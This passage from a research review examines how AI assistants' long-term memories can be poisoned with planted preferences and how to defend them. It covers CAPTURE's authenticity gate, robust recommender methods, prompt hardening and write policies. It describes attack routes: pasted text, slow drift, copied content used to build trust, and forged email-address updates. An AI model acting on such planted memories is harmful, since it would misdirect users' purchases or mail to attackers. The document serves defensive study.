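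Hossain and colleagues prove that, against a fixed attacker, the best rule that reads the whole history is never worse than the best rule that reads only the clues. The whole-history rule is strictly better if claims with the same clues can have histories that point to opposite answers. They found signs of this in 12 of the 32 combinations of recency and channel in their data. On a held-out part of the matched pairs, a classifier that read the whole history had error rates that added up to about 33%, half the total for the source filter.

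The word "fixed" limits the proof, which does not guarantee that the advantage would remain if the attacker adapted to the conversation. An attacker who sees the conversation can wait until the user mentions a new job and only then plant the request for short summaries.

### When a question is worth asking

An assistant can also ask the user, which gives it information that no rule could extract from the existing record. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that a claim is false at $\zeta$. If it makes the better guess, its chance of being wrong is the smaller of $\zeta$ and $1 - \zeta$. Let $\kappa$ be the cost of bothering the user, measured on the same scale as a wrong decision, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the answer is misleading. Asking and following the answer pays when

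$$\min(\zeta,\, 1 - \zeta) > \kappa + \varepsilon$$

In the researchers' tests, answers were wrong 8% of the time and the delay reduced usefulness by about 0.094. Adding the error rate to the lost usefulness gives 0.174, so the assistant should ask when it puts the chance of a false claim between about 17% and 83%. Hossain and colleagues offer these numbers only as an illustration, because they have not shown that lost usefulness and wrong decisions are on the same scale.

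The argument also depends on the user answering carefully. Someone who clicks "yes" to every pop-up will confirm a false preference as readily as a true one. *EgoVeil* (2026), which deals with privacy choices about first-person video, describes a stricter design that stores only preferences the user has explicitly confirmed or corrected. When a new preference conflicts with an old one, the system keeps the old one but stops using it. This design would keep out the Brand X page, but the assistant would also learn nothing the user had not taken the time to confirm.

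### How CAPTURE decides

Hossain and colleagues built a system, also called CAPTURE, that uses the history and can ask questions. A small language model reads each message, document or tool result and extracts any claim about the user's preferences, along with its source, scope and whether it sounds permanent. About seven in ten of these inputs contain no such claim.

A second component, the *authenticity gate*, then chooses among six actions. It can keep the existing belief, add a new one, restrict a belief to one setting, replace it, quarantine the claim or ask the user. It asks when its probabilities are spread widely over the six actions, with a threshold set to allow at most one question per twelve interactions.

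The gate keeps a list of numbers $h$ that represents its current view of the user. Between events, these numbers change according to a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f_\theta(h)$$

This lets the gate treat nine quiet days differently from nine quiet minutes. A system that only counts messages would see no difference.

The memory has separate layers for stable values, preferences tied to a setting or project, and passing goals. Confidence in an entry fades with the time since something last confirmed it, at a rate $\gamma$ of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 per day depending on the layer:

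$$c(t) = c_0\, \sigma(h_t)\, e^{-\gamma (t - t_0)}$$

Here $c_0$ is the confidence at the time of writing, $t_0$ is the time of the last confirmation and $\sigma(h_t)$ is an adjustment that the gate learns. If we ignore that adjustment, a stable value keeps 91% of its strength after nine days without confirmation, a contextual preference keeps 41% and a passing goal keeps 1%. Overwriting a stable value takes two confident statements from the user in different sessions, or three in the same session.

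*Quarantine* is for claims that the gate neither accepts nor discards. The system stores the claim but doesn't retrieve it, so it can't affect any answer. If suitable supporting evidence arrives within about 14 days, the claim becomes an ordinary memory; otherwise, the system removes it from the active store. A quarantined note about Brand X would disappear after about two weeks unless the user said something to support it. In the researchers' tests, 58% of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked ended this way.

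### The main test

The D-PREFGUARD benchmark has 2,400 simulated episodes of 12 to 20 turns. Some contain genuine changes of mind, which may be sudden, gradual, recurring or limited to one setting. Others contain sarcasm, typos and weak hints, or one of three kinds of attack. Language models wrote the text, and the 480 test episodes came from a different model family than the training episodes.

In the table below, an attack succeeds only if the false preference affects an answer. StateMem is a simple system in which a new claim replaces any older claim it contradicts. The adaptive attacks in the third column come from an attacker who has a copy of the defence.

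| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints saved as preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency rule | 51.6% | not tested | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| StateMem | 34.8% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Source filter | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Matched Transformer | 15.9% | 27.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

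Against ordinary attacks, CAPTURE beat the source filter on every measure in the table. It followed almost as many genuine changes as the recency rule, which let in more than four times as many attacks. (These rates come from different sets of episodes for attacks and genuine changes, so their totals can't be compared with the 66% limit.)

CAPTURE was also trained on labelled examples of attacks and genuine changes, while the simple rules were not. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the design, the researchers trained a Transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, with the same labels, history and elapsed times. It could also quarantine claims and ask questions, but it had no separate timescales and no differential equation. Its attack success rate was 4.4 points higher than CAPTURE's. Moving from StateMem to CAPTURE cut successful attacks by 23.3 points,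 and the Transformer achieved about four-fifths of that reduction. Most of the benefit therefore came from training a model to make these decisions, and CAPTURE's more elaborate design added less.

The source label remained useful, since removing it from CAPTURE raised attack success by 14 points. Removing the questions raised attack success by 5 points and lowered the share of genuine changes the assistant followed by 3.6 points.

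CAPTURE was much better than StateMem at recognising preferences that depend on the setting. When a user wanted short answers in one setting and long ones in another, CAPTURE correctly limited each preference to its setting in 71% of cases, while StateMem did so in 4%.

### Text that the user pastes

The source filter is much weaker than its average suggests against attacks that arrive on the user's own channel, where 43.6% succeeded, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE. When attacks arrived directly in outside content, the filter let through only 4.8%, compared with 7.0% for CAPTURE. For poisoned summaries, the rates were 11.6% for the filter and 10.0% for CAPTURE.

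Hossain and colleagues call this *same-origin contamination*. In their version, an attacker plants a claim in a document, and the user later pastes that passage into the chat. The text is correctly labeled as coming from the user, although the attacker wrote it. The "Summarize with AI" buttons exploit the same weakness.

Same-origin attacks were also CAPTURE's main weakness and made up half of the attacks that got through. Another 21% were slow attacks, which repeat a small change over many turns until it looks like gradual drift. The researchers don't claim to have solved either problem.

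### An attacker who has the defence

An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. In this test, the attacker ran a copy of CAPTURE's gate, wrote 32 versions of each claim and sent the one that the copy seemed most likely to accept. This raised the attack success rate against CAPTURE from 11.5% to 24.7%, and same-origin attacks reached 38.1%. The rate against the source filter rose only from 20.0% to 22.1%. The difference between the two systems is within the margin of error, so CAPTURE no longer had a clear lead in security, though it still followed more genuine changes.

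The comparison probably favors the source filter, because the attacker changed only the wording, which the filter ignores, and kept each claim's channel and timing the same. An attacker who knew that an assistant used a source filter would try to get users to paste the claim, a method that already worked 43.6% of the time without rewording.

The researchers also recruited twelve outsiders, who wrote 240 attacks without seeing the system or its benchmark. These attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE, 22.5% against the matched Transformer and 26.3% against the source filter. These rates may be the fairest estimate of how often a skilled attacker without a copy of the defence would succeed. All of the tests used assistants with small models of 8 billion parameters, so the rates for current commercial products could be quite different.

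### Tests on other people's data

A gate trained on simulated episodes may have learned patterns specific to the program that generated them. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran CAPTURE on HorizonBench without retraining it. CAPTURE scored 0.78 for revising outdated beliefs, slightly below the recency rule's 0.79 and well above the source filter's 0.57. It did best at resolving contradictions, scoring 0.72 against the recency rule's 0.58. HorizonBench contains no attacks, so these scores don't measure security.

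In another test, 40 people used an assistant for two to three weeks and labelled the preferences it had extracted from their chats. The researchers replayed these conversations to each memory system and inserted six attacks per person. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE and 15% against the source filter, but the margins of error were too large to show which was better. The test also favoured CAPTURE, because whenever it asked a question, the replay supplied the answer from the participant's own labels, whereas real users would sometimes answer wrongly or not at all.

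### When a planted preference creates its own evidence

Quarantine and history both depend on later evidence being independent of the false claim. Research on recommenders gives a reason to doubt that it will be. Cosley and colleagues showed people manipulated predictions of how much they would like something in a 2003 study, *Is seeing believing?* According to Lam and Riedl, people tended to rate towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate. Nobody knew whether their opinions had changed or only their ratings. Lam and Riedl warned that shilling could be "doubly dangerous" either way, because misled customers would enter ratings that then misled others.

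With an assistant, a planted preference could influence the same person it describes. Suppose a note that the user prefers Brand X gets into active memory, and the assistant puts the drink on a shopping list. The user doesn't care much about brands and buys what is on the list. The assistant then records the purchase, which the user really did make, as further evidence of the preference.

The error is in how the assistant interprets the purchase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who prefers Brand X buys it 90% of the time when it is on the list, and someone with no preference buys it 70% of the time. Each purchase should then multiply the odds of a real preference by $0.9/0.7$, or about 1.3. If the assistant forgets that it suggested the drink, it may assume that someone with no preference would buy Brand X only 10% of the time, and multiply the odds by 9. If the chance that the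 preference is real starts at 1%, three purchases should raise it to about 2%, but an assistant that made this mistake would raise it to 88%.

CAPTURE's quarantine prevents this while a claim is waiting, because the claim can't affect an answer and so can't cause a purchase. The quarantine gives no protection once a false claim is in active memory. The 40-person test couldn't reveal the problem because the participants had talked to an assistant with no lasting memory, and the researchers only replayed their words.

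The closest study of this effect in assistants is *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026). The study simulated 300 users with personal details drawn from US census data, such as age, job and type of housing. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant. Assistants with memory often repeated a detail from an earlier session or took it for granted, and the user confirmed it or let it pass. The system then recorded the detail again, despite instructions to save only what the user had said.

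Few of the repeated details were wrong, but users corrected the wrong ones only 31% of the time. In 45% of cases the system recorded the wrong detail again, and in 33% it was still the model's best guess at the next check. Removing the assistant's mentions of certain details for ten sessions reduced how often users revealed those details, by about twice as much as expected from the effect on single replies. This suggests that each mention makes later ones more likely.

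The study used personal facts and no attacker, and its users were language models except in a pilot with eight people. It therefore shows how the loop could work, but gives little evidence of how often real people would confirm a planted drink preference.

Kaneko and colleagues weakened the loop by telling the assistant not to state or assume personal details unless the user raised them. This cut the share of replies that mentioned such details from 54% to 12%, with no loss of helpfulness. But the assistant could still use what the user had preferred in earlier sessions, so the instruction would probably not stop it from suggesting Brand X.

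Assistants may also count silence as agreement, as with the audiobook suggestion that the user ignored. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* tested this more widely. One model with Mem0 acted on 26% of such proposals, and on 53% when the researchers also gave it their text. Telling agents whether the user had accepted each proposal helped some models considerably.

An assistant could get better evidence of whether the user wants Brand X by leaving it off a few shopping lists, since a user who really wants it will probably add it. This follows from the arithmetic above, but none of these studies tried it.

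Even that test can't settle every case, because a suggestion may change what someone wants. In laboratory experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 70.1% of people assigned to talk with an AI chose an AI for their next conversation, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a person. If months of shopping lists gave the user a real taste for Brand X, the planted note would have become true. Hossain and colleagues count an update as genuine if the user's preference has changed, whatever the cause, and the user has expressed or confirmed it. By that definition, CAPTURE would be right to save the new preference.

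## Can robust collaborative filtering protect one person's memory?

A robust algorithm leaves false data in and limits how far it can change the result, whereas a detector tries to find the false data so that someone can remove it. The robust approach would suit an assistant's memory, because nobody would have to decide whether the note about Brand X is genuine.

The median is the simplest robust statistic. If 950 honest customers give a drink 3 stars and 50 fake ones give it 5, the mean rises to 3.10 but the median stays at 3. The median depends only on the rating in the middle, so it stays at 3 until the fakes make up half of the ratings. Statisticians call that share the *breakdown point*. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since a single sufficiently extreme value can move it any distance.

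### Robust versions of matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation has the same weakness as the mean. Let $p_u$ be the list of numbers for user $u$, $q_i$ the list for item $i$ and $\Omega$ the set of known ratings. The usual method picks the lists that give the smallest total squared error:

$$\min_{p,\,q} \sum_{(u,i) \in \Omega} \left(r_{u,i} - p_u \cdot q_i\right)^2$$

An error of three stars counts nine times as much as an error of one, so a few extreme ratings can pull hard on the result. An *M-estimator* replaces the square with a function $\rho$ that grows more slowly. A common choice comes from the statistician Peter Huber:

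$$\rho(e) = \begin{cases} e^2/2 & \text{if } |e| \le k \\ k|e| - k^2/2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All ratings with an error above $k$ have equal influence on the estimate. With $k = 1$, the estimate for the drink is 3.05, so the fake ratings shift it half as much as they shift the mean.

In *Robust Collaborative Filtering*, Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007) built a matrix factorisation method on M-estimators and studied its stability under noise and spam. The method could produce better recommendations than existing algorithms, but they concluded that M-estimators did not add significant stability.

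*Least trimmed squares* goes further and ignores the worst-fitting ratings completely. It puts the squared errors in order, from the smallest $e^2_{(1)}$ to the largest, and minimises the sum of only the first $h$:

$$\min_{p,\,q} \sum_{j=1}^{h} e^2_{(j)}$$

A program can do this by fitting the model, dropping the ratings with the largest errors and fitting it again. *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization* (Cheng and Hurley, 2010) used trimming to make standard factorisation more robust. The operator has to choose $h$ without knowing how many ratings are fake. In the example, keeping 950 of the 1,000 ratings removes every fake, while keeping 970 leaves 20 fakes in and gives an estimate of 3.04. If $h$ is too low, the method also discards honest ratings from people with unusual tastes.

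The next table applies these ideas to the ratings of a single drink. The trimmed column drops the worst-fitting 5%, rounded down.

| Ratings | Mean | Huber, $k = 1$ | Trimmed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 honest 3s, 50 fake 5s | 3.10 | 3.05 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 10 honest 2s, 21 fake 5s | 4.03 | 4.52 | 4.10 | 5 |
| No honest ratings, one fake 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, all three robust methods end up further from the honest opinion than the mean does. They follow the majority, and most of the accounts that rated this drink are fake. An attacker who pushes an unpopular product only needs to outnumber that product's honest raters, which may take a couple of dozen accounts on a site with millions of customers. This may partly explain why M-estimators did so little for stability. Matrix factorisation also gives each fake account its own list of numbers, and training can adjust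 that list until the account's ratings no longer look like errors.

### Leaving suspects out

Mehta and Nejdl combined robust fitting with their PCA detector. Their algorithm marks the users the detector rates most suspicious, then learns a singular value decomposition (SVD), a form of matrix factorisation, with those users' contribution set to zero. This doesn't require deleting any accounts, so a real customer who is flagged should still be able to get recommendations.

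Mehta and Nejdl called the algorithm highly effective, but a real operator would find it difficult to choose how many users to treat as suspects. One version in the tests used the exact number of fakes, which no operator knows. The other always used 7% of users. On a site with 943 users, that would mean ignoring 66 people even if nobody was attacking it.

Other early methods had different drawbacks. In 2006, Mobasher, Burke and Sandvig replaced individual neighbours with the average profile of a group of similar users. This made the average attack much less effective and raised the typical prediction error only from 0.74 stars to 0.75 or 0.76. But grouping works less well against the dissimilar fake profiles that Cheng and Hurley described in 2009. With 5% fake profiles, their attack increased the number of predictions of four stars or more by 40%, compared with about 10% for a simple average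 attack.

A year after the grouping study, Sandvig and colleagues tried rules such as "people who liked these films also liked that one". For average attacks of less than 15%, the system recommended the target to 0.1% of users, while a nearest-neighbour system recommended it to between 80% and 100%. The rules achieve this by never recommending an item that too few people have liked. They cover less of the catalogue as a result, and the segment attack still worked against them.

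### A recent successor

Work on robust factorisation continues. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, have since revised their preprint and published software for their method, Robust Discrete Matrix Completion. The method only predicts ratings that a customer could actually give, such as 3 or 4 stars but not 3.4. Let $X$ be the table of known ratings. In simplified form, the method looks for two further tables that are nearly equal:

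$$\min_{L,\,Z} \sum_{(i,j) \in \Omega} \rho(X_{ij} - L_{ij}) + \lambda \|Z\|_* \quad \text{with } L \approx Z$$

$L$ contains only permitted star values and has to fit the known ratings. The robust function $\rho$ stops large errors from dominating that fit. The penalty on $Z$ favours a table that a few underlying patterns can explain. The algorithm updates one table at a time and brings the tables closer together in each round.

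Archimbaud and colleagues prefer this method to removing suspicious accounts first. They cite work by Adamopoulos that found that such removals do lasting harm, and warn that a standard test for extreme values could discard every 5-star rating. After adding nuke attacks to 100,000 MovieLens ratings, they judged the method robust to manipulation. However, they kept only the 939 films, out of 1,682, that had at least 20 ratings, and left out the films on which an attacker can most easily outvote honest customers.

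As in the attack studies, researchers tested all these methods on fakes they had made themselves.

### A guarantee that improves with a customer's history

Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a limit on the damage that fake ratings can do. It applies to what they call *linear* algorithms, which predict a customer's ratings from a mixture of two distributions. One, $P_Y$, is what the algorithm would have learned from honest customers alone, and the other, $P_Z$, is what it would have learned from the fakes alone. If the fakes supply a share $r$ of the data, the mixture is

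$$P = (1-r)\,P_Y + r\,P_Z$$

As Ann rates more drinks, the algorithm gives more weight to whichever distribution predicts her ratings better. Suppose fakes supply 10% of the data, and $P_Y$ gives each of her ratings a probability of 80% while $P_Z$ gives it 40%. Each rating then halves the odds in favour of $P_Z$, so after five ratings the weight on $P_Z$ has fallen from 10% to about 0.35%.

The theorem covers a customer who has rated $n$ products:

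$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Distortion here is how much the predictions with and without the fakes differ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the $n$ products. Because $P$ is a mixture, it gives any series of ratings at least $1-r$ times the probability that $P_Y$ gives it, so the total divergence over the series can't exceed $\ln(1/(1-r))$. Dividing by $n$ gives the bound on the average.

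For a system that predicts only "like" or "dislike", Van Roy and Yan turn this into a limit on lost accuracy:

$$\text{loss of accuracy} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln \frac{1}{1-r}}$$

In one example, a system is right 80% of the time without manipulation. If manipulators supply 10% of the ratings, it can still be right 75% of the time, provided each new user rates at least 21 products before getting recommendations. By the same formula, it would need 139 ratings from each user if half of the data were fake.

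The manipulators may coordinate and know every honest rating. But the proof assumes that the user's own ratings follow $P_Y$, meaning that the honest data describe the user correctly. The theorem doesn't require the system to discard any honest ratings, but new users face a long wait and the operator must choose a suitable algorithm.

The limit is also an average over products, and Van Roy and Yan chose it knowing that it doesn't guarantee anything about a single product. A marketer could make fakes that rate every drink except Brand X exactly as honest customers do. Ann's ratings of other drinks would then never reduce the fakes' 10% weight. If honest data gave her a 20% chance of liking Brand X, the fakes would raise it to $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1$, or 28%.

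Nearest-neighbour methods lack even the average guarantee. When such a system makes a bad prediction for Ann, her next rating may remove an honest neighbour and leave the fake ones in place, so a longer history doesn't always help. Van Roy and Yan added fake profiles to Netflix ratings and compared three algorithms. The nearest-neighbour algorithm's distortion was far above the theoretical limit. The other two, a linear algorithm and one that becomes linear as the data grow, stayed below the limit and were reasonably accurate.

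### Influence that a rater has to earn

The *influence limiter*, which Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarised in 2008, works whatever the share of honest raters. It processes ratings in the order they arrive and records how much each one changes the prediction for Ann. When Ann later rates the item herself, the system checks whether that change brought the prediction closer to her opinion or moved it further away. Rater $j$'s credit is a small starting amount plus the total improvement so far:

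$$R_j = \frac{c}{n} + \sum_i \left(\text{error before } j\text{'s rating of } i - \text{error after it}\right)$$

The limiter scales down $j$'s influence on the next item so that $j$ can do at most $R_j$ damage. Here $n$ is the number of fake identities the operator wants to withstand, and $c$ is the total damage the operator will accept.

To see how quickly credit grows, take $c = 1$ and $n = 100$, and measure error as the square of the gap between the prediction and the truth. The system thinks that Ann has a 0.2 chance of liking each of four new drinks. Ben, an honest rater, knows that she will like them all, and pushes each prediction up as far as the limiter allows:

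| Correct ratings so far | Ben's credit | Highest prediction he can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.560 | 0.77 |

A new fake account is also limited to 0.22 on its first item. If Ann then dislikes the drink, the account loses its credit and has no further influence on her recommendations. An attacker can make the account useful first and misleading later, but the later damage can exceed the earlier help by at most $c/n$.

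Under mild technical assumptions about the attacker's strategy, Resnick and Sami proved that an attacker with up to $n$ fake raters can't cause more than $c$ of immediate damage in total across all items. Raters who want as much influence as possible do best by rating honestly.

This protection also makes the system ignore part of what new honest raters know. The information lost from each of them grows slowly, at most in proportion to $\log(n/c)$. In the example, Ben needs two correct ratings before he can move a prediction to about 0.5. Ben would need eight if the operator wanted protection against a million fakes instead of 100.

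Resnick and Sami also proved that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard a similar amount of information from every honest rater, because a lucky guesser and a real expert look alike until they have made many ratings. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, the system has to ignore every rater.

Two limitations of the theorem matter for assistants. It counts only a rating's immediate effect on Ann's prediction, so an attacker might do further harm by distorting later calculations. It also caps the net damage across all items, not the damage to any single item, so an attacker could earn credit on a hundred drinks and use it all to distort the prediction for Brand X.

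Simpler trust scores can make an attack more effective. In *Is Trust Robust?*, O'Donovan and Smyth scored each account by how often its ratings correctly predicted those of other accounts, including the fakes. For the drink with 10 honest ratings of 2 and 21 fake ratings of 5, a fake account agrees with 20 of the other 30 raters and scores 67%, while an honest one agrees with nine and scores 30%. In their tests, adding these scores let attackers shift the target's prediction further than they could with no trust score.

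O'Donovan and Smyth then tested accounts against only 100 others, chosen for qualities such as age or diversity. The best version reduced the shift by 75%. The influence limiter avoids the problem because it uses only Ann's own later ratings as the test.

### One entry and no majority

In the memory of 500 entries described earlier, only the planted entry mentions drinks, so every method returns the attacker's answer, as the last row of the earlier table shows. The other 499 entries may all be genuine, but they contain nothing about drinks to weigh against it. A program can't take the median of sentences either. It could take a majority vote among entries that answer the same question, but it would need several of them.

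A provider could fit a robust factorisation to the memories of many users and discount the note about Brand X if similar people rarely care about brands. However, this method would also discount a note about a nut allergy, just as a test for unusual entries would flag one. Robust methods are more promising where a system is designed to learn from many people's choices, as in reward factorisation, because honest users can outnumber fake ones.

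A long history helps less than Van Roy and Yan's theorem might suggest. An assistant could compare how well two explanations of its user, one with the planted claim and one without, predict what the user does. If the claim is about drinks, though, only choices about drinks would show which explanation is better, and someone who has chatted with the assistant every day for a year may not have made any.

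### Giving sources a track record

The influence limiter is a better candidate because it doesn't need a majority. Websites, email senders and connected apps would take the place of raters. A new source's claims about the user would have almost no effect, and the source would gain influence as the user's choices confirmed its claims. This is an inference from Resnick and Sami's work, whose proofs cover ratings and not memories.

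The assistant would need a reliable way to test each claim. A recommender can check a claim against the rating Ann eventually gives the drink. An assistant could treat a purchase as confirmation, but it should give credit only for choices it did not prompt, to avoid the feedback loop described earlier.

Most sources also make too few claims about one person to build a record. A web page that the user reads once would stay at its starting credit. That is the right result for the Brand X page, but an airline's email confirming a vegetarian meal would have no more influence than that page.

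A provider could solve this by pooling each source's record across users, though this would somewhat reduce their privacy. It would then face the problem of net damage. A newsletter could make accurate claims about a thousand readers and use the resulting trust to get one false claim accepted about where a finance chief sends files. The total error might still be within the limit.

One remedy would be to weight each possible error by the harm it could do. If a wrong file address counted as 1,000 times worse than a wrong drink, a source with a credit of 0.56 could influence a shopping list but could hardly affect the address. Someone would still have to set a weight for every kind of claim, and an attacker would look for one that was too low.

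The system must also decide what counts as one source. If the user's whole inbox counted as one, a stranger's email would benefit from the credit earned by years of accurate receipts. An attacker could get around separate credit for each web address by registering a new address and starting again. The operator could choose a very large $n$, but if addresses are practically unlimited, Resnick and Sami's second theorem applies and the only safe course is to ignore new sources. Neither arrangement would protect against text that the user pastes, since it would arrive with the user's own credit.

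### Requiring a second source

An assistant could instead save a claim only when two independent sources support it. Suppose one source in 1,000 contains the planted claim. If the sources are independent, the chance that both contain it is one in a million. If the attacker who planted the claim in the first source also controls the second source half the time, the chance is one in 2,000. Requiring a second source then only halves the attack's chance of success, instead of dividing it by 1,000.

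The rule also rejects true claims. If each source has a 30% chance of mentioning a genuine new preference, two independent sources will both mention it only 9% of the time. CAPTURE's quarantine rejects fewer true claims because it allows about two weeks for supporting evidence to arrive.

Sources can agree without being independent. Brand X's marketers can publish the claim on ten websites, and other sites may copy it in good faith. An assistant can also create a second source by saving a summary of the page and later treating the summary as separate evidence. Yang and colleagues found extra memories after an agent had followed a planted instruction, and those memories could support a false claim in the same way.

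Copying can also earn a bad source a good reputation. Oostendorp and Sami's *The Copied Item Injection Attack* describes contributors who copy highly rated content to gain influence over a site's recommendations. The paper reports evidence of this on Slashdot, a news discussion site where ratings of past contributions affect how prominently later ones appear. A source could build trust in the same way by copying accurate facts about a user before adding a false one.

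The influence limiter offers some protection against this because it rewards a source only for changing the prediction. A source that repeats what the assistant already predicts earns nothing. Simply counting the sources that agree offers no such protection. A provider could count pages with the same owner or nearly the same wording as one source, but an attacker can hide the ownership and have a language model reword each page.

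### Checking memories against one another

*Consensus checks* look for agreement among memories. A-MemGuard, a defence published in 2025, compares the reasoning that several memories related to the current task lead to, and treats a memory as suspect if its reasoning differs from the rest. When it catches an error, it saves a lesson in a separate store, which the agent consults before later actions. Its developers reported that it cut attack success by more than 95% on their benchmarks, with little loss of usefulness.

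This kind of check suits an agent that has done similar jobs many times. If four records of past exports show the file going to the company's own server and a fifth shows it going to an unknown address, the fifth stands out. The same comparison could catch a memory that looks harmless when a filter checks it alone, including one that causes harm only in a particular context.

A majority check compares only the memories the retriever returns. If the retriever returns five entries, an attacker who gets three matching false entries among them determines the result, whatever else is in the store. A group of fragments such as those in Mem-Collusion could be even harder to catch, because no fragment has to contradict the others. When the only relevant entry is the planted one, the check has nothing to compare it with.

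A consensus check can also reject a real change in what the user wants. A user whose assistant has recorded nine notes about their liking for long explanations may say once that they now want short ones. The new note conflicts with all the others, just as a planted one would. If the check trusted the majority, the assistant would keep giving long answers until the user had repeated the new preference often enough for the new notes to outnumber the old ones.

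## Which defences work on assistant memories, and what do they cost?

Researchers have built defences for every step of an attack, from when the assistant reads the hostile text to when it acts on the stored entry. Unlike consensus checks, most of these defences can judge an entry even when no other entry supports or contradicts it. They usually cause the assistant to learn less about its user, and few of the tests measure that loss well.

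### Warning the model before it reads

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the assistant's standing instructions, which is known as *prompt hardening*. Pulipaka and colleagues put a short block at the end of each assistant's instructions that told the model to treat instructions inside documents as data, and not to update memory from outside content alone unless the user confirmed the information.

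They also tried a version optimised by GEPA, a program that tests a set of instructions on attacks and ordinary requests, then uses a language model to analyse the failures and suggest better wording. The final text was almost 2,000 characters long. Its main rule was that the assistant may save something only when the user's own typed message asks it to.

*Content marking* adds markers that show the model where the untrusted text begins and ends, and a reminder after the document that repeats the warning. The researchers tested it alone and together with the simple instructions.

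The table shows how often assistants that write their own memories stored a false memory meant to change their behaviour, such as a brand preference. In each pair, the first figure is for the original attack and the second is for an adaptive attacker who had the prompt containing the defence.

| Model | No defence | Simple instructions | Optimised instructions | Marking | Marking and simple instructions |
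|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
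| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The stronger defences almost eliminated the attack on Claude and Gemini. On Kimi, the optimised instructions worked nearly as well against the ordinary attack, but the adaptive attacker raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. (For DeepSeek, the paper's text gives the adaptive figure as 21.8% instead of 25.2%.) The pattern was similar for action goals, such as leaking data, where the adaptive attacker raised Kimi's rate under the same instructions from 2.5% to 37.5%.

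No single defence was best for every model, but a company only has to protect the model it uses. If each company chose the defence with the lowest worst-case storage rate across the two attacks, that rate would be at most 3.4% on every model except DeepSeek. For GPT-5.5, combining a 2.6% storage rate with the retrieval and use rates from the end-to-end tests gives an overall attack success rate of about 1.5%, down from 58%. The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the original, so a better one probably exists and these estimates are optimistic.

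Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether either set of instructions interfered with wanted memories, using 840 direct requests to remember something. The assistants saved a memory in all but one case, and 95.1% of the requests produced a memory with the right content. But the defences allow direct requests, and ChatGPT saves most memories unasked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) detected no user command for 96% of the entries it studied, and in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) the figure was 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates. An assistant that strictly followed the optimised instructions would save none of these. The test also couldn't show whether marking interferes with wanted memories, because none of the requests came with a document.

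Another drawback of the optimised instructions is that they tell the assistant not to mention the hostile text. Even Claude would probably give no warning, so the user would not learn that the document was hostile.

A separate model can also scan the document first and remove the hostile passage. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the best scanner flagged almost every attack, raised no false alarms and located the passage at least 95% of the time. But the passages came from only 20 templates, so the scanner may do worse on other attacks.

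### Deciding what to write

Dash and colleagues recommend a narrow write policy as the first defence, since OpenClaw, which saves less freely than HERMES, stored far fewer planted memories. *MemBubble* (2026) contains an example, though its purpose is to build a benchmark. The model may save only what it can support with a word-for-word quotation from the user, and must skip one-off requests and facts that aren't about the user. This policy would keep out the claim on the Brand X page, unless the user pasted it into the chat.

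Models don't follow such policies reliably. In *AdaMem* (2026), explicit feedback improved a written policy, but the model still rejected only about a fifth of the items it should have left out. A genuine quotation can also mislead. The five models in *Remembered as Brief* (2026) stored a user's passing remark as a trait in 78% to 100% of cases, with no attacker involved.

A separate check between the assistant and its memory is stricter. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) built one in *When Agents Remember Too Much* for office assistants that process email and calendar invitations automatically. An attacker only has to send such an assistant a message, perhaps one saying that a colleague has a new email address. The assistant saves the address as a routine update, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the email goes to the attacker.

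Torres and colleagues tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems and four models. The systems stored the hostile content about 98% of the time, and the attack then changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time on average. Polite, descriptive messages were much harder to detect than orders. PromptArmor, the detector that did best in MPBench, caught 85% of the orders and 6% of the descriptive messages.

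The researchers' defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels of write policy. At the first, a language model simply judges whether a memory would be useful. At the second, it scores the memory from 0 to 1 for origin $o$, trust $r$, type $t$ and usefulness $u$, and a program combines the scores:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1 - o)$$

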